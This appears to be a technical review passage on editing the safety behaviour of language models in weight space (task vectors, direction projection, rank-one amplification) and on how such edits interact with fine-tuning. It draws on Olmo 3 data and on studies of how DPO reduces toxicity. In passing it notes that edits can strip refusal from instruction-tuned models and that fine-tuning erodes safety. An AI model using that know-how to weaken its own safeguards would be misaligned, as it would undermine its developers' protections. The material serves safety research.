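# Editing safety behaviour in fine-tuned language models and combining edits with training

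## Base models, fine-tuned models and edits to weights

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. Developers usually shape how a model handles dangerous requests by training it further on examples of good behaviour. They can also make a weight-space edit by computing a change, from a few hundred examples or from the difference between two existing models, and applying it directly to the weights. Researchers have used such edits to reduce toxic output, strengthen or remove refusal, and repair models that had lost some of their safety. Most edited models have already gone through several rounds of training, and many go through more afterwards. Researchers have not settled whether an edit works as well on such a model as on an untuned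 one, or whether it lasts through later training.

### From pretraining to a downstream fine-tune

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released a checkpoint, or saved version of the weights, from every stage of training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe training the version with 7 billion weights on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and then on 50 billion tokens for handling long documents. The result is a base model, meaning a model after pretraining only. It produces plausible continuations of text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. The developers deliberately included some instruction data in the 100-billion-token stage, so the boundary between base and fine-tuned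 models is not sharp.

Next, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts with desired answers, so that it learns to hold a conversation and decline some requests. The SFT set for Olmo 3 Instruct, the chat version, contains about 2.15 million prompts, about 110,000 (5%) of them from three safety collections. The developers started this SFT run from a checkpoint they had already fine-tuned to write out its reasoning, not from the base model. Starting from that checkpoint raised a trial model's average benchmark score by 3.3 points. An "SFT checkpoint" can therefore be the product of more than one fine-tune.

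Preference training then uses pairs of better and worse answers. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. In many of the Olmo pairs, a model with 32 billion weights generated the preferred answer and a model with 0.6 billion generated the rejected one. The last stage was reinforcement learning on chat, mathematics and code, in which the model generates answers and training reinforces those that score well.

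Most of the change in safety occurred during SFT. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured how often the final answers of each Olmo 3 7B checkpoint gave substantive help with harmful requests. On the SORRY-Bench test set, the rate was 39.0% for the base model, 3.0% after SFT and 3.9% for the finished Instruct model. On a second set, AILuminate, it was 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. DPO raised the rate, but the developers' own safety score, on which higher is safer, barely changed (89.5 after SFT, 89.9 after DPO), so the two evaluations give different results for DPO. The developers' score ended at 87.6. The stages after SFT improved capability, with the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rising from 65.1 after SFT to 79.6 after DPO and 87.3 for the finished model. However, the finished model was slightly less safe than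 the SFT checkpoint on all three safety measures.

The finished model, called an aligned model, has been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Users may then fine-tune it for their own purposes. Many use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small low-rank addition to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed. Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the data is harmless. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) reports this effect after LoRA training on school mathematics problems.

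### Weights, activations and directions

A weight matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another by multiplication. For each token in a prompt, the model keeps a list of a few thousand numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer updates by adding the output of its matrices. These lists are activations, and they depend on the prompt, while the weights stay the same.

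A direction is a list of the same size as an activation, scaled to length one. Multiplying an activation $h$ by a direction $d$ gives a single number, $d^\top h$, which measures how far the activation points that way. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, find directions by contrast. They run one set of prompts that brings out a feature and one that does not, record the activations at the last token of the user's message, and subtract the averages:

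$$v = \operatorname{mean}_{x \in D^+} h(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{x \in D^-} h(x), \qquad d = v / \lVert v \rVert$$

If one set contains harmful requests and the other harmless ones, this method can yield a safety direction, which separates the two kinds of request and affects refusal. The idea that models represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. It does not always hold. For example, Glass and colleagues mention that models can represent the days of the week as a circle. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) rely only on the weaker claim that approximate linearity is common and stable enough for interventions to work.

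### Three kinds of edit

**Adding a vector to the weights.** Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the task vector: the weights after a fine-tune minus the weights before it. Writing all the weights of a model as one long list $\theta$, the edit is

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda \tau$$

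The number $\lambda$ sets the strength, and Ilharco and colleagues choose it on held-out data. With $\lambda = 1$ and the original starting model, the formula returns the fine-tuned model. It becomes an edit when $\theta$ is some other model, or when $\lambda$ is negative in order to remove a behaviour.

A safety vector is a task vector, or the difference between two task vectors, meant to capture safe behaviour. Ordinary alignment trains helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the difference between a model's weights before and after alignment reflects both. To isolate harmlessness, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, fine-tune an aligned model on harmful questions with compliant answers and subtract the resulting weights from the original ones.

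**Projecting a direction out.** Let $W$ be a matrix whose output goes into the residual stream. A projection edit removes everything that $W$ contributes along $d$:

$$W' = W - d d^\top W$$

If $d$ is the first axis of a two-dimensional space and $W$ would have produced the output (3, 4), the edited matrix produces (0, 4), and the first component is zero for every input. Other matrices can still add to the same direction, so people who want to remove it from the whole model edit every matrix that writes to the residual stream. To remove several perpendicular directions, the edit subtracts a sum of terms, one for each direction. ProFS, a toxicity-reducing edit from *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024), does this.

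**Adding a rank-one update along a direction.** The opposite change strengthens what is already there:

$$W' = W + a\, d d^\top W, \qquad a > 0$$

With $a = 0.5$ the output (3, 4) becomes (4.5, 4). The added matrix has rank one because each of its columns is a multiple of $d$. Setting $a = -1$ in the same formula gives a projection along a single direction. Glass and colleagues credit this amplification to 2025 work by Shairah and colleagues, and note that it cannot induce an absent feature because it only scales an existing component. This kind of edit therefore needs a model that already has some tendency to refuse, so the choice between a base and an aligned checkpoint matters.

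Vector addition needs two checkpoints whose weights have the same shapes, and it can change every weight in the model. Projection and amplification need only the model and two sets of prompts.

### Activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner and colleagues, 2023) takes the difference between the activations of two prompts, such as "love" and "hate", at some layer and adds it to the activations at that layer during later use. Whoever runs the model can switch this off, whereas an edit to the weights is saved in the model file and is present in every copy of it.

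Some steering can be done by editing the weights instead of changing activations at run time. Removing a direction $d$ at run time means computing $h - d(d^\top h)$. Since $h = Wz$ for some input $z$, this equals $(W - dd^\top W)z$, the output of the projected matrix. Adding a constant offset is different, because the offset does not depend on $z$ and no change to $W$ can reproduce it. Glass and colleagues call the weight version "embedded steering", but it is still a weight-space edit.

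Results on run-time steering do not necessarily apply to changes in weights. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) proves that, for a simple block that adds a computed term to its input, fine-tuning the output weights and steering after the block can each express functions that the other cannot. Fine-tuning the output weights changes only the computed term, whereas steering applies the same change to both the term and the input.

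### The order of training and editing

Write $T$ for a round of training and $E$ for an edit.

*Tune then edit*, $E(T(\theta))$, is the common case because most models people download have already had instruction training, usually by someone other than the person editing them. Repairing a model's safety after fine-tuning also follows this order. Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat on tasks such as Hindi instructions or code, then add the safety vector. They call the chat model "base", although it is already aligned.

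*Edit then tune*, $T(E(\theta))$, occurs when a developer edits a safeguard into the weights before release and customers then train the model further. Glass and colleagues consider this most pressing for providers of open-weight models, who expect users to fine-tune, but it also affects closed providers that sell fine-tuning as a service.

Edit-then-tune is usually *tune, edit, tune again*, $T_2(E(T_1(\theta)))$, if we count earlier training. All five models that Glass and colleagues edited and then fine-tuned were already instruction-tuned, though readers may assume otherwise from the "base" columns in the results. The pattern also occurs within a developer's pipeline. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, the team ran two midtraining runs in parallel, merged the resulting weights and continued training. The merge was an edit between two training stages, made to improve capability rather than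 safety.

Stacking means applying two or more interventions to one model. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) say it is needed because requirements change over time. For example, a user might correct a fact in a model and later have to compress the model for a phone. In their experiments, the order of the interventions often strongly affected the result.

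### What studies measure

| Measure | What it counts | Better | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | A classifier's rating of generated text | Lower | Nonsense can pass as harmless |
| Refusal rate | Share of requests the model declines | Higher, on harmful requests | Harmless requests |
| Attack success rate | Share of harmful test prompts that obtain a harmful answer | Lower | Empty or garbled answers count as safe |
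| Over-refusal | Share of harmless requests the model declines | Lower | Harmful requests |
| Perplexity | How badly the model predicts ordinary text | Lower | Refusal and instruction-following |
| Benchmark accuracy | Share of test questions answered correctly | Higher | Whether the edit did its job |

Uppaal and colleagues measure toxicity by giving a model prompts known to provoke it and scoring the continuations with an automatic classifier. Glass and colleagues measure refusal by giving a model 100 harmful prompts and having another language model label each reply as refusal or compliance. *DataShield* (2026) reports attack success rates on three sets of harmful prompts to show how fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data affects a model. Latif and colleagues report a similar measure, the unsafe rate, and warn that rates from different judges are not interchangeable, so comparisons are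 safest within one study.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token of a reference text. A perplexity of 30 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. The usual accuracy benchmark is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, on which random guessing scores 25% on average.

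A good score on one of these measures can hide a failure on another. When Uppaal and colleagues applied their edit to GPT-2 medium without first protecting the direction that carries common words, toxicity fell from 48.00 to 9.91, compared with 26.83 with that protection. But perplexity rose from 29.70 to 94.89, and the model wrote gibberish. In the audit by Latif and colleagues, VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, reached a final answer on only 63.8% of the AILuminate requests. Of those answers, 18.3% were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would have cut the unsafe rate to 11.7%. A model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate, and only a separate set of harmless requests will reveal that it is useless. Kolbeinsson and colleagues also found that general accuracy was a poor proxy for whether one intervention had survived another.

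### What "works as well" can mean

Saying that an edit works as well on a tuned model as on a base model can mean that it produces the same absolute gain in safety, the same final level of safety, or the same loss of capability. When the models start at different levels of safety, an edit can be equal by one of these measures and unequal by another. On SORRY-Bench, the Olmo 3 base model has an unsafe rate of 39% and the SFT checkpoint has a rate of 3%. If an edit lowered both rates to 2%, the final level would be the same, but the gain would be 37 points on the base model and 1 point on the SFT checkpoint. If each model also lost one point of benchmark accuracy, the absolute loss would be equal, but the loss per point of safety gained would be 37 times as high on the SFT checkpoint.

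Small gains are also hard to tell from noise. On a test of 100 prompts, one point is a single answer.

Edits that remove refusal can reduce it more in instruction-tuned models than in base models. The five instruction-tuned models that Glass and colleagues edited refused 90% of harmful prompts on average before the edit. A base model has had little or no training in refusal, so there is much less refusal to remove.

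## What the mathematics predicts when an edit meets training

Training and editing both change the same weights, so one expansion can describe a model that receives both. It predicts when the two effects should add and gives reasons why an edit might have less effect on an aligned model than on a base model.

### When two effects add

Let $S(\theta)$ be a safety score, with higher values safer, and let $a$ and $b$ be two changes to the weights, such as an edit and the change that fine-tuning makes. Write $S(0)$ for the score of the unchanged model, $S(a)$ and $S(b)$ for the scores after one change, and $S(ab)$ for the score after both. The interaction is

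$$I = S(ab) - S(a) - S(b) + S(0)$$

When $I$ is zero, the gain from both changes together equals the sum of their separate gains. The combined gain is smaller than that sum when $I$ is negative and larger when $I$ is positive.

For small changes, a second-order expansion gives an estimate of each score:

$$S(\theta + a) \approx S(\theta) + g^\top a + \tfrac{1}{2} a^\top H a$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, the slope of $S$ with respect to each weight. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how each slope changes as the weights move. When the four estimates go into the formula for $I$, the slope terms cancel, and so do the terms that contain only $a$ or only $b$. The cross term remains:

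$$I \approx a^\top H b$$

The derivation needs a smooth score, such as the average log-probability of a refusal. The share of prompts refused moves in jumps.

The cross term grows with the size of both changes and with the curvature. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?*, prove that it cannot exceed $K \lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert$, where $K$ is the largest curvature in the region that the two changes span. Direction matters too. If $v_k$ are the principal directions of curvature and $\lambda_k$ their strengths, then

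$$a^\top H b = \sum_k \lambda_k (v_k^\top a)(v_k^\top b)$$

The two changes can therefore interact strongly only if both have a component along a shared direction in which the score curves sharply. Uppaal and colleagues relate their projection edit to the gradient of DPO, so that edit and DPO might overlap in this way.

Perpendicular changes can still interact. Take $S = x + y - 3xy$ at the origin. Moving 0.1 along either $x$ or $y$ alone raises $S$ by 0.1, but making both moves raises it by 0.17 instead of 0.20 because of the cross term $-3xy$. *Real-Time Joint Audio-Video Generation by Parallel Adapter Composition* (2026) applies the same expansion to two LoRA updates in a video model and notes that the ordinary overlap between them bounds the cross term only if the curvature is about equal in all directions. A small cosine between a safety vector and a fine-tuning update is therefore weak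 evidence that the two are compatible.

Two updates with zero interaction can still combine badly. Ji and colleagues construct two scores, $x - 2y$ and $y - 2x$, and two updates that each raise one score by $\varepsilon$ and lower the other by $2\varepsilon$. The effects add exactly, so the combined model is worse than the original on both scores. A safety edit that reduces capability and a fine-tune that reduces safety could combine in the same way.

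Their experiments found many such failures. They randomly perturbed the weights of instruction-tuned models, picked the best perturbed model for each of two tasks, and averaged the pair. Across 525 pairings on five models, the averaged model beat the starting model on both tasks only 26.9% of the time, although the mean gain was positive. Screening and validating the candidates raised the rate to 53.1%. These were random perturbations tested on capabilities, so the rates do not apply to safety edits.

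*A Second-Order Perspective on Model Compositionality and Incremental Learning* (2024) shows that if the starting weights sit at a minimum of the loss, the approximate loss of an averaged model is no higher than the average of the individual models' losses. This guarantee offers little protection when one of those models is very unsafe.

### Curvature at an aligned checkpoint

The expansion looks different at a base model and at an aligned one. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, take $S$ to be the average log-probability of the desired answers and assume that alignment has already brought it to its maximum. At a maximum the slope $g$ is zero, and a change $b$ lowers the score by about

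$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, b^\top F b$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how much a change in the weights alters the model's output probabilities. At this idealised maximum, $F = -H$.

A base model has had little safety training, so the slope of its score is probably far from zero, and a well-chosen edit can raise the score in proportion to the edit's size. The same edit to a perfectly aligned model can only leave the score unchanged or lower it. Real aligned models fall between these cases because they still answer some harmful requests.

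The same formula also covers repair. Suppose that fine-tuning moves an aligned model by $b$ and lowers its safety score by 0.5 points, and that the edit is $-b$. The edit also lowers the score by 0.5 points if it is applied to the original model, but after fine-tuning it restores the original weights and therefore the original score. The separate effects sum to $-1$ and the combined effect is zero, so the interaction is $+1$. An edit that looks useless or harmful on an aligned model may therefore work well on one that fine-tuning has damaged.

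Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how this curvature changes between checkpoints. They estimated the Fisher matrix from refusals to harmful prompts and took its largest eigenvalue in each layer. In most layers, the value after alignment was about a hundredth of the baseline model's. Fine-tuning the aligned model on 100 harmless examples raised the value for one matrix in the last layer 11.2-fold. A cross term estimated at one checkpoint may therefore be badly wrong at the next.

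Both papers find that a few directions dominate the safety curvature, but Springer and colleagues describe those directions as sharp, whereas Guo and colleagues find the aligned model much flatter than its baseline. These findings are compatible if "sharp" means sharp relative to other directions in the same model. Some of the flattening may also arise because Guo and colleagues' estimate uses squared gradients, which shrink when a model already gives the refusal a high probability.

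Springer and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning can move the weights along the sensitive directions even when its first step is perpendicular to them, because the gradient changes direction as the weights move. Under their assumptions, early in training, the displacement along those directions grows at least as the square of training time, and the damage at least as the fourth power. Doubling the training time would multiply the leading term of the damage by 16. A projection that removes the sensitive directions from only the first step would not prevent this drift.

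Their main experiments support part of the argument. An overlap score between the weight change and the sensitive directions separated most harmful datasets from harmless ones under full fine-tuning, but it did not clearly track harmfulness under LoRA. They did not measure how the gradient turns, which they consider to require too much computation.

### Weight disentanglement

The cross term concerns a single score. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, ask instead when adding several task vectors changes a model's outputs without interference. Let $D_t$ be the set of inputs that belong to task $t$, and suppose that these sets do not overlap. A model has weight disentanglement if

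$$f\Big(x;\ \theta_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t \tau_t\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\ \theta_0 + \alpha_t \tau_t) & \text{if } x \in D_t \\ f(x;\ \theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to no task} \end{cases}$$

When tasks are disentangled, each task's vector affects the model only on inputs from that task. If safety and mathematics were disentangled, a safety vector would change the model's answers to harmful requests but not its answers to equations.

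One explanation for disentanglement was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the outputs change almost linearly. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using eight image-classification tasks. Adding all eight task vectors to the smallest model raised its average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4%. Adding them to a linear approximation of the model gave only 57.1%, so much of the gain came from the nonlinear part.

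They then trained the linear approximation itself, a method known as tangent-space fine-tuning:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\ \theta_0 + \tau) = f(x;\theta_0) + \tau^\top \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$$

In this model, the changes that two vectors make to the output add exactly. Task vectors trained this way reached 76.5% when added together. Their advantage over ordinary task vectors was smaller on the largest model, where they reached 88.5% and ordinary task vectors reached 85.1%.

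Pretraining appears to create the disentanglement. When the researchers fine-tuned randomly initialised networks and added the resulting vectors, accuracy stayed near chance, even though each network had partly learned its own task. They did not compare base with instruction-tuned checkpoints, so the result does not show whether alignment makes later edits easier or harder to combine.

In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove that, in the linear approximation, disentanglement follows if different tasks rely on separate internal features. They acknowledge that real tasks often share features, in which case the guarantee fails. A medical model might use the same features to answer a question about drug doses and to recognise a request for poison.

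Disentanglement is also defined only for tasks with separate inputs. That suits a safety vector combined with a mathematics fine-tune, but safety training and a refusal edit both act on harmful prompts, so we cannot use disentanglement to predict how their effects combine.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, applied the tangent-space idea to language-model safety. They tested the plain safety-vector method of Bhardwaj and colleagues on three fine-tuned Llama 3 models. It cut the unsafe rate from 80.2% to 2.0% on the code model and from 47.1% to 4.2% on the mathematics model, but raised it from 8.3% to 23.3% on the medical model. Their own method trains the safety vector in the tangent space and scales it down in layers where it overlaps with the fine-tune. With this method, the unsafe rates were 4.6% on the code model, 1.8% on the mathematics model and 0.9% on the medical model.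 Because the method changes both the vector and its scaling, these figures do not isolate the benefit of tangent-space training. The final model is also ordinary and nonlinear, so exact additivity no longer holds.

### When order matters

Two fixed vectors commute: $\theta + a + b$ and $\theta + b + a$ are the same model. A projection does not generally commute with training, because its effect depends on the weights it finds. Let $P = dd^\top$ be the matrix that keeps only the component along direction $d$, and let $\Delta$ be the update from training. Then

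$$\text{tune then edit:}\quad (I-P)(W+\Delta) \qquad\qquad \text{edit then tune:}\quad (I-P)W + \Delta$$

In these two expressions, $I$ is the identity matrix, not the interaction. Subtracting the first result from the second leaves $P\Delta$, the part of the training update along the removed direction.

Suppose one column of a weight matrix is $W = (3, 4)$, training adds $\Delta = (2, 1)$, and the edit sets the first coordinate to zero. Training first gives $(5, 5)$, which the edit changes to $(0, 5)$. Editing first gives $(0, 4)$, which training changes to $(2, 5)$, adding 2 units back along the direction the edit removed. If $\Delta$ had been $(0, 1)$, both orders would have given $(0, 5)$.

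Order also matters when an edit strengthens a direction. If training comes first, an edit that multiplies the first coordinate by 1.5 turns $(5, 5)$ into $(7.5, 5)$. If the edit comes first, the result is $(4.5, 4) + (2, 1) = (6.5, 5)$. The edit amplifies what training has already added, but not what it adds later.

These sums hold $\Delta$ fixed. In practice training from the edited model would produce a different $\Delta$, because the gradient depends on the starting point. A simple case shows how. Suppose that the training loss is quadratic with Hessian $H_{\text{train}}$, and run the same plain gradient descent from $\theta$ and from $\theta + a$. After $n$ steps of size $\eta$, the two models differ by

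$$(I - \eta H_{\text{train}})^n a$$

If the edit lies along a direction of curvature $\lambda$, a fraction $(1 - \eta\lambda)^n$ of it remains after $n$ training steps at learning rate $\eta$. With $\eta\lambda = 0.01$, 100 steps leave 37% of the edit; with $\eta\lambda = 0.0001$, they leave 99%. Training should therefore undo an edit along directions that the training data strongly constrains and preserve it along directions that the data barely constrains. Measuring the direction $d$ after training can also give a different result, because training changes the activations.

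Two rounds of training, such as SFT and DPO, do not commute either. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) proves that for one gradient step on each of two losses, the gap between the orders is proportional to $\eta^2$. *Commutator Memory* (2026) writes it out as

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2 (H_B g_A - H_A g_B)$$

where $AB$ means a step on loss $A$ followed by a step on loss $B$. The first step moves the weights, so the second uses a slightly different gradient. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) warns that an optimizer with internal state can add a larger gap, proportional to $\eta$. Most language-model training uses such an optimizer and takes many steps, so the formula describes how order dependence begins and not how large it becomes.

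### Ceilings and the choice of scale

Two interventions can seem to interfere simply because a refusal rate cannot exceed 100%. The following numbers are invented:

| Model | Refusal rate | Odds of refusal | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either intervention | 80% | 4.0 | 1.39 |
| With training | 95% | 19.0 | 2.94 |
| With the edit | 92% | 11.5 | 2.44 |
| With both | 97% | 32.3 | 3.48 |

Training alone raises the refusal rate from 80% to 95%, and the edit alone raises it to 92%. Adding both gains to 80% predicts a refusal rate of 107%, which is impossible. The measured rate with both is 97%, so the interaction is $97 - 95 - 92 + 80 = -10$ points, which appears to be a serious clash.

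Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, have no upper limit. On that scale, additive effects predict odds of $19 \times 11.5 / 4 \approx 54.6$, or a refusal rate of about 98.2%. The observed 97% is a little lower, so the interaction is still negative, at about $-0.52$, but most of the apparent clash disappears.

The interaction can change sign depending on the scale used to measure it. If the model with both interventions had refused 98.5% of requests, the interaction would have been $-8.5$ percentage points, suggesting interference, but about $+0.18$ in log-odds, suggesting synergy.

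One reason to prefer log-odds is that, when a model chooses between two tokens, they equal the difference between the tokens' scores, so changes that add in the scores also add in the log-odds. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats the effects of prompt examples and activation steering as additive in log-odds and reports that this predicts their joint effects well, but it does not study weight edits. Benchmarks also pool prompts of different difficulty, and effects that add in log-odds on each prompt need not add in the log-odds of the pooled rate.

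Ceilings affect the comparison between base and aligned models. The invented edit multiplies the odds of refusal by 2.875, which raises the refusal rate by 24 percentage points from a starting rate of 50%, by 12 points from 80%, and by only 3 points from 95%. An edit with the same effect in log-odds would therefore look much weaker on the better-aligned model.

Interactions near the ceiling are hard to detect with small samples. With 100 independently drawn prompts for each of the four models, the standard error of the log-odds interaction would be about 0.87, larger in magnitude than the estimate of $-0.52$. With 1,000 prompts each, it would be about 0.27, and the estimate would still fall just short of the usual threshold for significance. Testing all four models on the same prompts and comparing their responses prompt by prompt would usually give a more precise estimate.

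### Testing the predictions

Researchers could check the cross term's prediction without further training. Halving both the edit and the fine-tuning update should cut the interaction on a smooth score to a quarter, and halving only one should cut it to a half. If the interaction does not shrink this way, the changes are too large for the expansion. To predict whether order matters, researchers can compute $P\Delta$ before running any safety test. If it is close to zero, reversing the order of a projection and a fine-tune should matter only to the extent that the starting point alters the training. The order effects that Kolbeinsson and colleagues found were mostly between other kinds of intervention.

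The ceiling argument predicts that the aligned model will gain fewer percentage points than the base model but a similar amount in log-odds. If its log-odds gain is also smaller, the ceiling doesn't fully explain the difference, and the vanishing slope at an aligned optimum becomes a more plausible explanation.

All of these predictions except the algebra of projections depend on the local shape of the score, and real updates may be large. The exact interaction is an average of the curvature over the whole region between the four models:

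$$I = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 a^\top H(\theta + sa + rb)\, b \; dr\, ds$$

Measuring $H$ at the starting point is enough only if it changes little across that region. Ji and colleagues say they have not established the necessary bounds for the language models they tested. In the CLIP experiments, interference between tasks grew once researchers scaled the task vectors beyond their original length.

Large updates can nevertheless combine well. In *Thinking at the Right Size*, Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) distilled a Qwen3 base model into a smaller one and recorded the weight change. They then added that change to small models cut from three post-trained versions of Qwen3. The resulting models were comparable on mathematics to models distilled separately from each version, and slightly worse on other tasks, mostly for the versions trained to reason at length. The loss also stayed low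 along straight lines between the base and post-trained weights. A weight change computed on a base model can therefore carry over to models post-trained from it, at least for capabilities, though the experiment did not measure refusal.

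## What fine-tuning leaves in the weights

Projection and amplification can only act on what the weights already contain. Researchers who have compared models before and after safety training generally find that most of the original structure remains. They disagree about whether the part that matters for safety is separate enough to edit without damaging other abilities.

### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

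*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai et al., 2024) studies GPT-2 medium, a small 24-layer base model, before and after DPO training against toxic text. The model had no instruction training, so the results concern toxic continuations, not refusals.

They looked for toxicity in the MLP blocks, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. Each block in this model has 4,096 neurons, and its output is a weighted sum:

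$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The key vector $k_i$ determines how strongly neuron $i$ responds to $x$, and the value vector $v_i$ is what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Keys and values are weights, and $m_i$ is an activation.

To find the toxic value vectors, the researchers trained a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies the activations by one learned vector. They used 561,808 internet comments with toxicity labels, and the probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then kept the 128 value vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the probe. A value vector makes some tokens more likely and others less likely, and many of these vectors most increased the likelihood of swear words, insults or sexual terms.

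The vectors also affected what the model wrote. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, subtracting one of them from the final-layer activations lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe vector lowered it to 0.245. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to between 23 and 24 in both cases.

DPO lowered toxicity further, to 0.208, at a similar perplexity, yet it barely changed the weights. Every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, and the toxic value vectors were still there. (This is a loose bound, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 differ by 14% of that length.) The activations $m_i$ of the toxic neurons did fall. Lee and colleagues concluded that many small changes in earlier layers had together shifted the residual stream away from the toxic keys, so that the model bypassed the toxic vectors instead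 of losing them. They also showed that the model's toxicity could return to its original level without retraining.

Most value vectors in the earlier layers had moved in the opposite direction to the shift in the residual stream. They still produced the shift because GPT-2's inactive neurons have small negative activations instead of zeros. If a value vector changes by $-\delta$ and its activation is $-0.1$, the neuron adds $+0.1\,\delta$, and thousands of these contributions add up. The researchers suspect that DPO spreads the change so thinly because it penalises departures from the original model's outputs, but they did not test this.

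If the bypass account is right, an edit that targets toxic value vectors should have the same targets before and after DPO, but less effect after it. Deleting neuron $i$ removes $m_i v_i$ from the residual stream, so if DPO has already halved $m_i$, the deletion removes half as much.

### How much of DPO's effect the toxic neurons explain

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the reduction in toxicity comes from dampening toxic neurons. They trained GPT-2 medium and three larger pretrained models with DPO, using the same 24,576 answer pairs as the earlier study. Then, in each original model, they set chosen neurons to their average activation after DPO, a technique called activation patching. If dampening the toxic neurons explained DPO's effect, patching those neurons alone should have reproduced most of it.

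Patching the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the toxicity probe reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. The share was less than a quarter even in GPT-2 medium, which both teams studied. Yang and colleagues, including Andrew Lee, the first author of the GPT-2 study, therefore call the earlier explanation incomplete.

In both studies, the weights hardly moved. The value vectors in all four models had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their earlier versions. But these small changes shifted activations across the network. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of MLP neurons contributed less to the toxicity direction and the rest contributed more, for a net reduction.

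The researchers sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, according to whether the value vector points along the toxicity probe or against it, and whether the neuron's average activation was positive or negative before DPO. A neuron can add toxicity if it has a toxic value vector and a positive activation, or an anti-toxic value vector and a negative activation. In the other two groups, the neuron already reduces toxicity, and DPO strengthens that effect.

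They patched the groups cumulatively. Dividing each drop in toxicity by the drop from DPO gives these shares:

| Neurons patched | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 closest to the toxicity probe | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Toxic value, positive activation | 41.2% | 3.1% | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| Plus anti-toxic value, negative activation | 98.2% | 12.2% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
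| Plus toxic value, negative activation | 104.8% | 41.2% | 74.5% | 85.1% |
| Plus anti-toxic value, positive activation | 121.2% | 85.5% | 93.8% | 116.8% |

Patching all four groups of neurons together reduced toxicity nearly as much as DPO did, or more. It could exceed DPO because it left out the neurons that DPO had moved towards toxicity. However, the patched models did slightly worse than the DPO models on a measure of overlap with real Wikipedia text.

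The rows do not give each group's independent share, because the researchers added each group on top of the previous ones, and the increments could differ in another order. In Llama, for example, the four groups accounted for about equal parts of the reduction when measured by their contributions along the probe. But patching the first group alone, roughly 61,000 neurons, achieved 3.1% of DPO's effect, while patching the last group as well as the other three added 44 percentage points.

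To check their account, Yang and colleagues imitated DPO without training. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction reduced toxicity. This matched or beat DPO's toxicity score in every model, again with somewhat lower overlap with the Wikipedia text. They present the method as a change to activations, but it could also be a weight-space edit if each neuron's factor is fixed, because multiplying a neuron's activation by 0.99 has the same effect as multiplying its value vector by 0.99.

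Their account suggests a possible conflict between DPO and projection. Suppose a base model's activation has a component of $+2$ along a toxicity direction, and DPO lowers it to $-1$, partly by strengthening anti-toxic neurons. An edit that projects the direction out of every matrix sets the component to 0 in both models, which would help the base model but undo some of DPO's reduction. If DPO had lowered the component only to $+0.5$, the same projection would still help, though by less. Yang and colleagues did not test this combination, but they found that subtracting more of the probe vector kept lowering toxicity while raising perplexity.

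### What safety training does to harmful inputs

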